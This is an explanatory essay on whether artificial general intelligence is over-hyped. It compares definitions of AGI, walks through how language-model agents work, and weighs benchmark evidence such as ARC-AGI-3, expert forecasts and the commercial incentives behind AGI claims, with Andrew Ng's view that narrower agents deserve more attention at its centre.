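# Is artificial general intelligence over-hyped, and would narrower language-model agents serve better?

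## What do AGI, narrow AI and language-model agents mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. Many AI researchers have made it their ultimate goal, though Kahn (2026) notes in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’ But no one can agree* that the term has no universally accepted definition. A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) in a loop with tools such as a mailbox or a web browser to work through a multi-step job. Such agents are more modest than AGI and are already on sale.

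Andrew Ng thinks people talk too much about AGI and should build agents instead. Ng was the founding lead of the Google Brain research team, co-founded the online-course company Coursera, and now runs AI Fund, which builds AI start-ups. In *Building Faster With AI* (2025), a talk to start-up founders in San Francisco, he said that AGI "has been overhyped" and called the rise of agents the most important trend in AI.

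There are two claims here. One describes how people talk about AI, and the other recommends what to build.

Ng argues that AGI is over-hyped in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a New Year letter to his readers. He thinks the term should mean AI that can handle every kind of intellectual work people do, and writes that companies promising AGI within a few quarters usually justify the promise by setting a much lower bar. He says the confusion misleads school pupils, who avoid whole subjects because they expect machines to take the work, and chief executives, who pick projects on the assumption that AI will soon do more than it will. PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* (2026) reports on an interview in which Ng said AI that meets his definition is "many decades away". If it arrives sooner than that, some of the claims he calls hype will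 only have been premature.

In Salesforce's *Andrew Ng on Building with AI*, Ng advises businesses to turn workflows that already have value into agents, piece by piece, rather than wait for AGI. Fast Company's *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026) reports his view that systems that use tools over many steps may bring more economic value in the near term than simply scaling up models.

Either claim could be true without the other. Someone who expects AGI in three years can still sensibly build an agent this year, and a person who agrees that AGI is over-hyped may find that agents fail too often to be worth using. Ng also has a financial stake in his advice, since his companies build and fund the kind of applications he recommends. He says the large laboratories benefit in a similar way, because talk of AGI helps them raise money. NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business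 To Make'* (2026) also quotes him on talk of human extinction, which he regards as a way to impress investors and obtain helpful regulation. That complaint needs separate evidence, because a system could fall far short of AGI and still do serious harm.

### What definitions of AGI measure

Most definitions of AGI compare machines with people. They disagree about what to compare.

In OpenAI's charter, the term means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Hanna and Bender, 2025, *The Myth of AGI*). Because the definition requires autonomy, a brilliant system that needs constant supervision would not qualify. The word "most" leaves room for jobs that machines cannot do. To judge whether a system meets this definition, one would need to know which jobs machines actually do better than people and how much of the economy those jobs make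 up, which exam results cannot establish.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI by cognitive ability instead. To qualify, a system needs at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of an adult with a good education. The definition doesn't require a system to hold a job or act on its own. The paper uses psychology's Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities, and gives AI systems the kinds of tests that psychologists give people. The results add up to an "AGI Score" from 0% to 100%, where 100% counts as AGI. The paper scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are both now more than a year old. Their abilities were narrower overall than those of well-educated people, but they were far better at some particular tasks.

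A system might also pass many tests because its training data contained something close to the answers. Definitions based on learning are meant to avoid this problem. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal measure adds up the reward an agent can expect across every environment a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler environments. Since the agent does not know in advance which environment it will face, it has to learn in order to do well.

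According to Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, François Chollet, another AI researcher, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks, and rejects performance as the measure. If two systems become equally good at a game, one after three practice rounds and the other after three million, a test of skill would score them the same, but the faster learner is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. His ARC-AGI benchmarks are meant to measure this efficiency with problems that are new to the system.

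Finally, some people define AGI as the ability to pass a particular test. This approach goes back to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to imitate a person in conversation. Ng has proposed a successor that he calls the Turing-AGI Test. A judge designs several days of work for a candidate, human or machine, who has a computer with internet access and ordinary office software. The candidate might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

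Ng prefers this test to the usual benchmarks because their questions are fixed in advance. Developers end up tuning their models to published questions, at least indirectly, and any fixed set covers only a small part of intelligence. A judge who keeps the task secret avoids this tuning. No judge can set every task, though, so a pass would be good evidence of AGI in Ng's sense but not proof.

The same system can count as AGI under one of these definitions but not another. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions that measure task performance. It failed under the psychological and learning-based definitions, and was unresolved under the economic one for lack of evidence that machines were replacing labour. One person chose the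 definitions and did all the scoring, so the exact results deserve little weight, but the general point doesn't depend on them. A machine that did most paid work better than people but could not learn to drive a truck would meet the definition in OpenAI's charter but not Ng's, since truck driving is one of his examples. This is how Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, could say in March 2026 that AGI had arrived while Ng thought it was decades away. Ng attributes their disagreement to definitions, according to a summary of a later interview in The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026).

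"General-purpose AI" and AGI are different things, despite their similar names. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses "general-purpose AI" for systems that can perform a variety of tasks and do not specialise in one function or domain. This definition requires breadth but not human-level ability. Chatbots, the image generator Midjourney and several models that control robots all meet it, so general-purpose AI already exists.

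Its opposite is narrow AI, a system that developers build and train for one task or domain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives self-driving cars as an example. The border is not sharp, because whether a system is narrow depends partly on how finely one divides up tasks. Although predicting protein structures seems like a narrow task, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3, which does this, as general-purpose because people can adapt such models to related work such as designing peptides.

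### How an agent works

A language model is a neural network, a large set of processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. During training, an algorithm has the network predict what comes next in a huge quantity of text and adjusts the connections to reduce its errors. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. The model produces a reply one small piece of text at a time, with each piece depending on everything before it. Because the training text covers law, cookery, programming and much else, one model can attempt tasks in all these fields.

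Ng compares the ordinary use of such a model to asking someone to type an essay from start to finish without using backspace. He says the results are surprisingly good, but neither people nor models do their best writing that way. In an agentic workflow, the model outlines the essay, looks things up on the web, writes a draft, criticises it and revises it, which takes longer but produces better work.

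Tools let the same loop do more than write text. For example, an office manager might want to know whether a printing firm has charged the right amount.

1. The manager types an instruction: check the firm's March invoice against our order, and draft a query if they differ. The agent's software puts this into a longer text, which also lists the available tools (search the mailbox, open an order, save a draft) and any standing rules.
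2. The model generates a plan: find the invoice, find the order, compare the totals.
3. The model generates a tool call. This is only a line of text in an agreed format, with the name of a tool and some search terms. The model cannot touch the mailbox itself. An ordinary program picks up the line, checks that the agent has permission and runs the search.
4. The program adds the result to the text. There are two March invoices, one for £480 and a corrected one for £450.
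5. The model runs again on the longer text. The plan assumed a single invoice, but the next step can depart from the plan, so the model calls for the corrected invoice and then for the order, which comes to £420. Each call repeats steps 3 and 4.
6. The model calls the tool that saves a draft, with a query about the extra £30, and then writes a closing message to the manager. That message contains no tool call, so the software stops the loop. Developers usually add other stops, such as a limit on the number of steps.

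A conventional script could not have done step 5 unless a programmer had foreseen the second invoice. But if the model had picked the wrong invoice at that step, the wrong figure would have stayed in the text and affected every later step.

Some agents have less freedom than this. A developer can fix the order of the steps and have the model carry out each one, or give the model a goal and let it choose the steps. Researchers used to argue about which of these designs should be called an "agent". In the Salesforce conversation, Ng suggested dropping the argument and treating agents as a spectrum, from systems that carry out a few steps to highly autonomous ones that plan and take many actions.

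### Three meanings of "narrower"

People who want narrower agents instead of AGI may want agents that do fewer tasks, use a smaller or more specialised model, or have less freedom to act. The invoice agent could be narrow in any one of these ways and not in the others.

To give it fewer tasks, its owner writes instructions and picks tools for invoices alone. The model underneath stays exactly as it was.

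Changing the model is a separate decision. The owner might switch to a small language model, which runs on an ordinary laptop and in 2025 usually had fewer than about ten billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Another option is a specialised model, such as one with extra training on accounts. A small model may still attempt any subject, though less well, and a specialised model may be very large.

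Agents also differ in what they are allowed to do. In the example, the agent can save a draft, but only a person can send it. This limits its autonomy, which is how far a system acts without someone approving its steps. Letting the agent search only the accounts mailbox limits its access, meaning the tools, accounts, data and networks it can use. An agent might send emails from a single mailbox without approval, or it might reach the whole company network but need a person to approve every step, and "narrow" doesn't describe either of these different arrangements very well.

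Most agents built for a single job seem to use a general model, and only their assignment is narrow. The evidence is what builders report about their own products, since a proper count would require firms to disclose which models they use. Ng, for example, says he often doesn't know which model one of his products runs on. His teams keep a set of tests for each product, run them whenever a new model comes out, and switch if the new one does better. They could hardly do this if the knowledge of the job were in the model rather than in the prompts, tools, data and checks around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise lists Claude Code, an agent for programming, among its examples of general-purpose AI.

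A general model is not ready to do every job it is given. In *Don't Believe The Hype!* (2025), Ng calls today's AI "general, but not that general". He would not trust a leading model by itself to screen résumés, and one of his teams needed a lot of customisation to get a decent résumé screener. Such customisation adds what the model lacks for one job and, unless the developers retrain the model, removes none of its other abilities. The model inside the résumé screener can still write software or summarise a contract, and only its instructions and permissions restrict it to résumés.

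So Ng's advice to build agents does not require giving up general models, and he benefits when they improve. In Bain's *Winning in the Agentic Era* (2026), he says agents his teams built a year earlier would now need less code, because the teams could remove much of the scaffolding around the model and let it do more by itself.

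## Have claims about AGI been inflated?

People who call AGI over-hyped object to two claims: that it already exists and that it will exist soon. Researchers can check the first against today's systems, but they have to wait until the predicted date to check the second. Until then, the forecaster's record gives some idea of how far to trust the forecast.

### The claim that AGI is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), four academics at the University of California San Diego, make the most careful case that today's language models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Their *Nature* essay, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, starts from a common informal definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They then try to remove demands that people make of machines but not of each other. Johnson, writing for the University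 of California, explains that they don't require a machine to be perfect, master every subject, think the way a brain does or surpass human abilities. No person is perfect or has mastered everything, so they think it unfair to ask that of a model.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, which the Turing test measures. In March 2025, other researchers at the same university found that judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the real humans as human. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues argue that leading models meet the first two tiers, and that the third can't be a condition of general intelligence because very few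 people meet it.

All of this evidence is behavioural. We judge other people intelligent by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way. Philosophers objected in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a Daily Nous blog post about the essay. Tim Maudlin asked readers to imagine an enormous look-up table that stores a suitable reply for every possible typed conversation. It would pass any test based on typed conversation with no intelligence at all. He added that when we judge a person, we also know that a human brain produced the answers, and that this knowledge supports the inference that the person is intelligent. Maudlin's example shows that good answers cannot prove intelligence. It is a weaker objection to the claim that good answers are evidence of intelligence, because nobody could build the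 table and any real system has to produce its answers some other way.

Another commenter, Daniel Story, points out that Chen and colleagues define AGI by the tasks humans can do, yet dismiss it as bias in favour of humans when critics object that language models can't control a body. They also dismiss the objection that models need far more data than children do, arguing that a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a single year. But by Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent, even though both play equally well. *Turing cycles* (2026), another reply, objects that the essay slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", since a system can have some general intelligence and still fall well short of most people's idea of AGI.

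*2026*, an essay from the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, uses a less demanding definition of AGI, the ability to figure things out, and declares that AGI is here. It describes a founder who asks an agent to find someone to manage relations with software developers. The agent searches LinkedIn, finds that job titles reveal little, looks for good conference speakers on YouTube, checks their Twitter accounts, and after 31 minutes drafts an email to one promising candidate. The essay acknowledges that agents still invent facts, lose track of what they are doing and sometimes confidently take the wrong approach. But its definition doesn't specify which things a system must figure out, or how often, so none of these failures can count against the claim that AGI is here, which makes the claim not very informative.

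Huang's announcement in March 2026 also depended on an unusual definition. Kahn recounts that the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI might start and grow a technology company worth $1 billion. Huang replied that AGI had been achieved, and pointed out that Fridman hadn't required the company to keep its value. According to R&D World, his example was an agent that creates an app that is briefly popular and then fades. In the same conversation, he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

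OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further when the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Information Age quotes him predicting that in a couple of years people will date the creation of AGI to about this time.

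Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has been less clear about whether AGI has arrived. Windows Central reported his suggestion that AGI might already have "whooshed by". In November 2026 he told a conference that nobody can draw a sharp line between a time before AGI and a time after it. People inflated this remark by sharing a clip of it online as an announcement that OpenAI had achieved AGI. 金融界's *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现？* (2026), a Chinese report on the episode, corrects this, noting that when Altman was asked about AI that designs its own successors without human supervision, he said OpenAI had "absolutely not" got there. Altman himself inflated AI's abilities in Abu Dhabi that month, when he said that AI is now smarter than the best scientists in most cases. Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени*, a Bulgarian report, notes that he gave no concrete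 evidence.

### The reply to the *Nature* essay

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of confusing high scores with intelligence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is one of the best-known critics of language models. The three share Ng's worry that developers tune their models to benchmarks. They add that each benchmark isolates a narrow skill, so a high score may be weak evidence of how a model will perform when conditions change. They cite medical studies in which models answered accurately even with key information missing, yet gave unstable answers after small changes to the questions.

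They also argue that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. Psychologists trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and the birds could then sort pictures they had never seen. Few would credit the pigeons with abstract reasoning. A more recent experiment asked people and language models to rate the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models usually gave a confident answer even when the prompt mentioned the uncertainty.

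That experiment is the best part of the reply, because it identifies a difference with practical consequences. A research assistant who never admits to being unsure is a liability even if most of the answers are right. But the experiment doesn't establish that the models lack general intelligence, since plenty of people are overconfident too.

The historical part of the reply is weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues complain that others have redefined AGI, in some cases as the ability to do economically useful work. But according to Kahn, when Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997, he was already describing systems that could be used wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Legg later coined the term independently. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also appeal to Legg and Hutter's formal definition, which measures an agent by the sum of its rewards, regardless of how it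 earns them. That definition supports their demand for breadth but not their argument about inner processes.

### How far short do models fall?

Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite *A Definition of AGI*, in which Hendrycks and colleagues try to measure the gap. Their scheme allots ten points to each of ten cognitive domains, and the sum is the AGI score. Marcus is also an author of that paper, so it doesn't independently support his view.

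| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Long-term memory storage means taking in new information and keeping it. One test is whether a system that has been corrected still applies the correction later without a reminder. Both models scored zero on the domain as a whole. New employees routinely remember corrections, so this gap may partly explain why a model with full marks in mathematics can still be frustrating to work with.

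An average can hide such a hole. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that adding up the domains lets brilliance in one make up for total failure in another, whereas in people the abilities depend on each other. Reasoning, for instance, needs working memory. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p)

Here each s is a domain score, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores reduce the result more. The result approaches the geometric mean (multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root) as p nears 0, and at p = −1 it equals the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. Fourati then averages M(p) from p = −1 to p = 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (his figure for the ordinary average) to 24%, and GPT-4's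 from 27% to 7%.

His objection is sound, but the new numbers depend heavily on how he handles zeros. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. That gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using one hundredth instead would have given about 39%. There is no psychological basis for choosing one value over the other, so the 24% is best read as a sign that GPT-5's abilities are very uneven.

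Google DeepMind researchers, including Legg, avoid the problem in a framework published in March 2026. As Kahn describes it, they would test a system and a representative sample of adults on ten cognitive faculties, and call the system AGI only if it at least matched the median adult on all ten. A high average would not make up for falling below the median on one faculty.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its scores can't settle whether Astra is AGI, but the scheme helps assess an older claim. In March 2023, Microsoft researchers described GPT-4 as an early, incomplete version of AGI in a paper that critics accused of hype. GPT-4 later scored 27% under the scheme, with zero for reasoning.

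### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

The best evidence for Brockman's claim comes from ARC-AGI-3, the latest of Chollet's benchmarks. It is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation behind the benchmark set the human standard by testing about 500 members of the public and, for each level, taking the median number of actions among the players who completed it. A model scores well by finishing levels in few actions, so it cannot do well by trying everything.

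People can solve all the games, though any one person may not solve every game. OpenAI estimated from the published game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

ARC Prize ran Astra with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that feeds a model its information and passes on its actions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context (the text a model has in front of it).

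OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. Its researchers found that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest messages. OpenAI switched on two features that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long record instead of cutting it off. With both on, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and generated about a sixth as much text.

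OpenAI concludes that a test should run a model the way customers do. ARC Prize accepts that it is fair to ask how models perform that way, but it wants to know how they perform in its standard harness, which gives every company's model the same plain interface and leaves the model to decide what to write in its notes. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with that. Using one harness for all also allows a fair comparison between companies, which is impossible if each brings its own.

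Both sides are right, but about different questions. The higher score is more useful for choosing a model to build an agent, because the agent will have those features. The lower score is better evidence of how much the model can do on its own. The harness matters a great deal here. Even with the reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features, far above its best result on the standard harness.

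OpenAI's presentation was misleading in one respect. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% in a table and discloses only in a footnote that Astra had the more helpful harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. That is still an eightfold rise. TNW also reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cleared every level, up from 30.2%. If a good harness can do that for another company's model, a near-perfect score is weak evidence that Astra in particular has reached AGI.

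ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games follow fixed rules, have definite goals and are much simpler than the real world. Another reason for caution is that Astra's eightfold gain on new puzzles came with almost no gain on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. OpenAI's announcement lists Astra at 61.2 on the index and Sol at 60.9.

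Ng's Turing-AGI Test, in which a judge sets several days of undisclosed computer work, would come closer to the open-ended conditions that ARC-AGI-3 leaves out. The argument about harnesses would also matter less, because the judge looks only at the finished work. But a lenient judge could pass a poor candidate, and two judges who set different tasks might reach opposite verdicts, so a convincing result would need several judges.

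### The claim that AGI is near

Executives' forecasts are often too vague to check. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", and at about the same time he told an interviewer that AGI had become "a very sloppy term". Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports that he more recently predicted people's expectations of AI will have "totally changed" by the end of 2027, a claim that almost any outcome would fit.

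Brockman has been more precise. In the spring of 2026 he said he was "70 to 80% there" and that it was extremely clear AGI would arrive within a couple of years, according to R&D World. By AGI he meant an AI that would still be uneven but could do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. One could check that forecast in about 2028. By September, however, he believed that OpenAI had already reached AGI. Either progress was faster than he had expected or he had changed his standard, and the mixed results for Astra make the second explanation at least as likely.

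Forecasters with less at stake give later dates, partly because they use stricter definitions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's April and May 2026 survey of a panel of experts, whose median date for AGI was 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records on past questions, gave 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the experts gave a median chance of 80%. The definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a system could meet Brockman's standard and still fail this one in dozens of occupations.

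In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The four-year gap is another sign that forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded.

These later dates are not necessarily more reliable. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that recent benchmark results had exceeded its experts' predictions, which suggests that the median expert substantially underestimates progress. Benchmarks are easier than whole occupations, so the error may not fully apply to forecasts of AGI, but it does make 2050 look more like a late estimate than a neutral one. Ng's estimate of "many decades" is later still, and to defend it he would need to explain why experts would overestimate progress toward AGI when they have underestimated progress on benchmarks.

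### Who gains from these claims?

The definition of AGI has had direct financial consequences at OpenAI. When Microsoft first invested in the company's for-profit arm in 2019, it became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's models short of AGI. According to Kahn, reports at the time said that OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when AGI had arrived. Microsoft could therefore have lost its position on the most valuable models if the board had declared AGI early. The Information later reported that a 2023 contract between the companies defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

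This is a strange definition of intelligence. A narrow product could meet it by selling well enough, while a machine as capable as any human might not if it were expensive to run. OpenAI was far from meeting it in March 2026, when Kahn wrote that the company had reportedly taken in $13 billion in revenue and burned $8 billion in cash the previous year, and did not expect to break even until 2030. Brockman could hardly have been using this definition in September.

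Companies also have a reason to present their test results favourably. TNW reports that Fortune compared saved copies of the Astra announcement and found that OpenAI had changed five figures after publication. The rate at which Astra invented facts in one test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, describe "benchmaxxing", in which a company repeats a test under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI gave a more innocent explanation, that models and settings often change in the last hours before a launch. OpenAI said that most tests vary by a few percentage points, and some of the changes favoured its competitors. Errors of a few points would not account for Astra's gain on ARC-AGI-3.

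Nvidia sells the chips needed to pursue AGI, and Sequoia addresses its essay to company founders, whose businesses it hopes to fund. Ng is not the only sceptic with an interest. Marcus built an AI company and sold it to Uber, and he has a reputation to protect after predicting for more than two decades that systems like today's would disappoint. Even ARC Prize has an interest, because demand for its next benchmark depends on AGI not having been achieved. These motives are a reason to check the claims, and some on both sides are still well supported after checking.

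Commercial interests can also raise the standard for AGI. Chen and colleagues complain that industry leaders demand perfect reliability or revolutionary discoveries because these would be profitable, and that the leaders then conclude that a system that falls short can't be generally intelligent. They have a point, since few human employees would meet that standard.

### Which claims were inflated, and which doubts failed?

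"AGI is here" is an inflated claim if AGI means what most listeners think it means, a machine that can do nearly everything a capable person can do with their mind. Huang and Sequoia could make the claim only by using a less demanding definition, as Ng complains. Brockman has better evidence, but the organisation that produced his best number rejects the conclusion. Chen and colleagues have a good case that language models possess some general intelligence, but their essay would have been stronger if it had claimed no more than that. People who say "AGI is near" exaggerate mostly by being too confident. Nobody has shown that AGI will not arrive by 2028, but Brockman had no grounds to call it extremely clear that it will.

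Several sceptical claims have also failed. In an October 2025 lecture, Marcus argued that the gains from larger models and more data had begun to fade, citing GPT-5's lukewarm reception. If he meant that progress was about to stall, he was wrong. On the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. His narrower point, that size alone will not solve the core problems, may still be right, because OpenAI credits Astra to advances in several kinds of training, not just scale.

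Marcus also holds that language models struggle with problems unlike those in their training data. There is still evidence for this, but it no longer holds as a general rule. In March 2026, Kahn wrote that ARC's older grid puzzles remained surprisingly hard for leading models. Six months later, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98.5% on the first version and 95% on the second.

Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that even a model that could solve the games would need many more actions than a person, because the model would have to learn by trial and error. It has since acknowledged that this was wrong. With OpenAI's context features, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

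## Is AGI a useful goal for AI research?

Whether researchers should work towards AGI is a separate question from how soon it might arrive. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that they shouldn't make it their goal. The sixteen authors work at universities, non-profits and companies such as Google and Hugging Face. They describe six "traps" that keep a field from choosing good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

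### The six traps

People who use the same word can wrongly assume that they share a goal, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the illusion of consensus. For example, Microsoft claimed in 2023 that GPT-4 was an early version of AGI. Aguilera Briones notes that the two sides in the dispute over this claim largely agreed about what the model had done, but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. Researchers who study fairness are more aware of this problem. They know that the mathematical definitions of fairness conflict, so careful authors state which one they are using.

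Vague concepts can also make weak results look strong, a trap that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call "supercharging bad science". They cite a claim that a model showed "imagination" because it could link the objects in a picture to a wider visual context. Using that word makes it easy to overlook whether the skill resembles human imagination. The term "AGI" encourages the same mistake on a larger scale, because researchers who never define it can count almost any improvement as a step towards it.

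Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence as an example of presuming value-neutrality, or treating a choice about what matters as purely technical. Legg and Hutter had to decide that intelligence consists in achieving goals and that simple environments should count for more, but the formula looks neutral because it is mathematical. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare intelligence to health, another word that implies that some conditions are better than others. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) similarly argues that research programmes and funders should explain why general intelligence is valuable instead of assuming that it is.

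Luck and money can also decide which goals a field adopts. In one example of this "goal lottery", researchers neglected deep learning, the method behind today's language models, for decades while the industry invested heavily in expert systems, an approach that later collapsed. Deep learning recovered in the 2010s partly because chips that suited it had become easy to get. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see a similar danger in economic definitions of AGI, since a goal can be profitable without being scientifically or socially worthwhile. They are even somewhat sceptical of Chollet's ARC benchmarks, because the publicity around them gives developers another leaderboard to compete on.

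They illustrate normalised exclusion, which means leaving affected people and other disciplines out of decisions, with image-recognition software that mistook Black people for gorillas. The mistake was still occurring more than eight years after the first reports. That case had nothing to do with AGI, but they argue that pursuing AGI makes exclusion worse, because a company that promises a machine expert in everything has less reason to consult human experts, and because so few organisations can afford the computing power to take part.

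### Generality debt

The remaining trap, generality debt, matters most for the choice between general and narrower systems. Developers fall into it when they rely on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions that somebody will eventually have to make. It is similar to technical debt, where a programmer takes a shortcut that saves time now but creates more work later.

Suppose a hospital wants software to draft discharge letters. The developers have to decide which records the software may read, which errors would be dangerous and who checks each letter. They can then test the software on a few hundred old cases. If the hospital instead buys an assistant "for anything staff need", nobody has to answer those questions before the purchase. A nurse who uses it to draft a discharge letter at the end of a long shift will have to answer them, probably without noticing.

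People can put off these decisions more easily because "general" has so many meanings. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight. For example, a system may be general because it performs many tasks, because developers can train it for any task, because it copes with data unlike its training data, or because it accepts many kinds of input, such as text and images. A system could have one of these properties and lack the others, so a model that accepts text, images and sound might still fail on an unfamiliar problem in all three. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also cite a finding that most papers do not define generality even when their argument depends on it.

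Aiming for generality also makes systems harder to test. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it, but a product advertised for every use has no specific conditions to test under. Developers often respond with a "holistic" benchmark, which tends to be a collection of separate tests that may not match anything users need. People rarely raise the underlying ethical question of which kinds of generality are worth having.

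A narrow agent built on a general model still has to be tested on its own task. The developer of the model in the invoice example probably never tested it on that firm's invoices, so the firm has to. Ng's teams do this by writing a set of tests for each product. Building on a general model and testing it later is often sensible, and it has let thousands of builders start without training a model of their own. It becomes a problem when they ship the product and never write the tests.

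### Would a better definition be enough?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take seriously the opposing view, that AGI is a good goal and only needs a better definition. They praise an earlier Google DeepMind proposal, by Morris and colleagues, that ranks AI in levels, much as the car industry ranks self-driving cars, and separates disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks. They admit they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps.

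They still reject AGI as a goal for three reasons. They want researchers to pursue many specific goals in many ways, whereas people often favor AGI as a goal because it would unify the field. They also think the term now has so many cultural associations that no definition can stop people from projecting utopias and catastrophes onto it. Finally, they think AGI draws attention to the technology and away from the people it should help.

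The second reason is persuasive, given that OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive could both announce AGI this year while meaning different things by it. The first is weaker, since some researchers can pursue AGI while others do something else, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that a shared goal may be crucial in cases like climate change. The third leads them to propose "supporting and benefiting human beings" if the field must have one overarching goal, but that is vaguer than any definition of AGI they criticise. Most of their examples also involve other kinds of AI, so they show that the traps are real but not how much worse AGI makes them.

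### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) also want to drop AGI, but they offer one goal to replace it. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was until recently at Meta, is a co-author.

They start from the claim that human intelligence isn't general. Evolution equipped people to survive in the physical world, so walking feels easy to us even though it is hard for a robot. Chess feels hard, and computers play it far better than people. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good only by human standards. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports LeCun's explanation that we lack the memory to search through enough possible moves. On this view, we seem general to ourselves because we don't notice what we cannot do.

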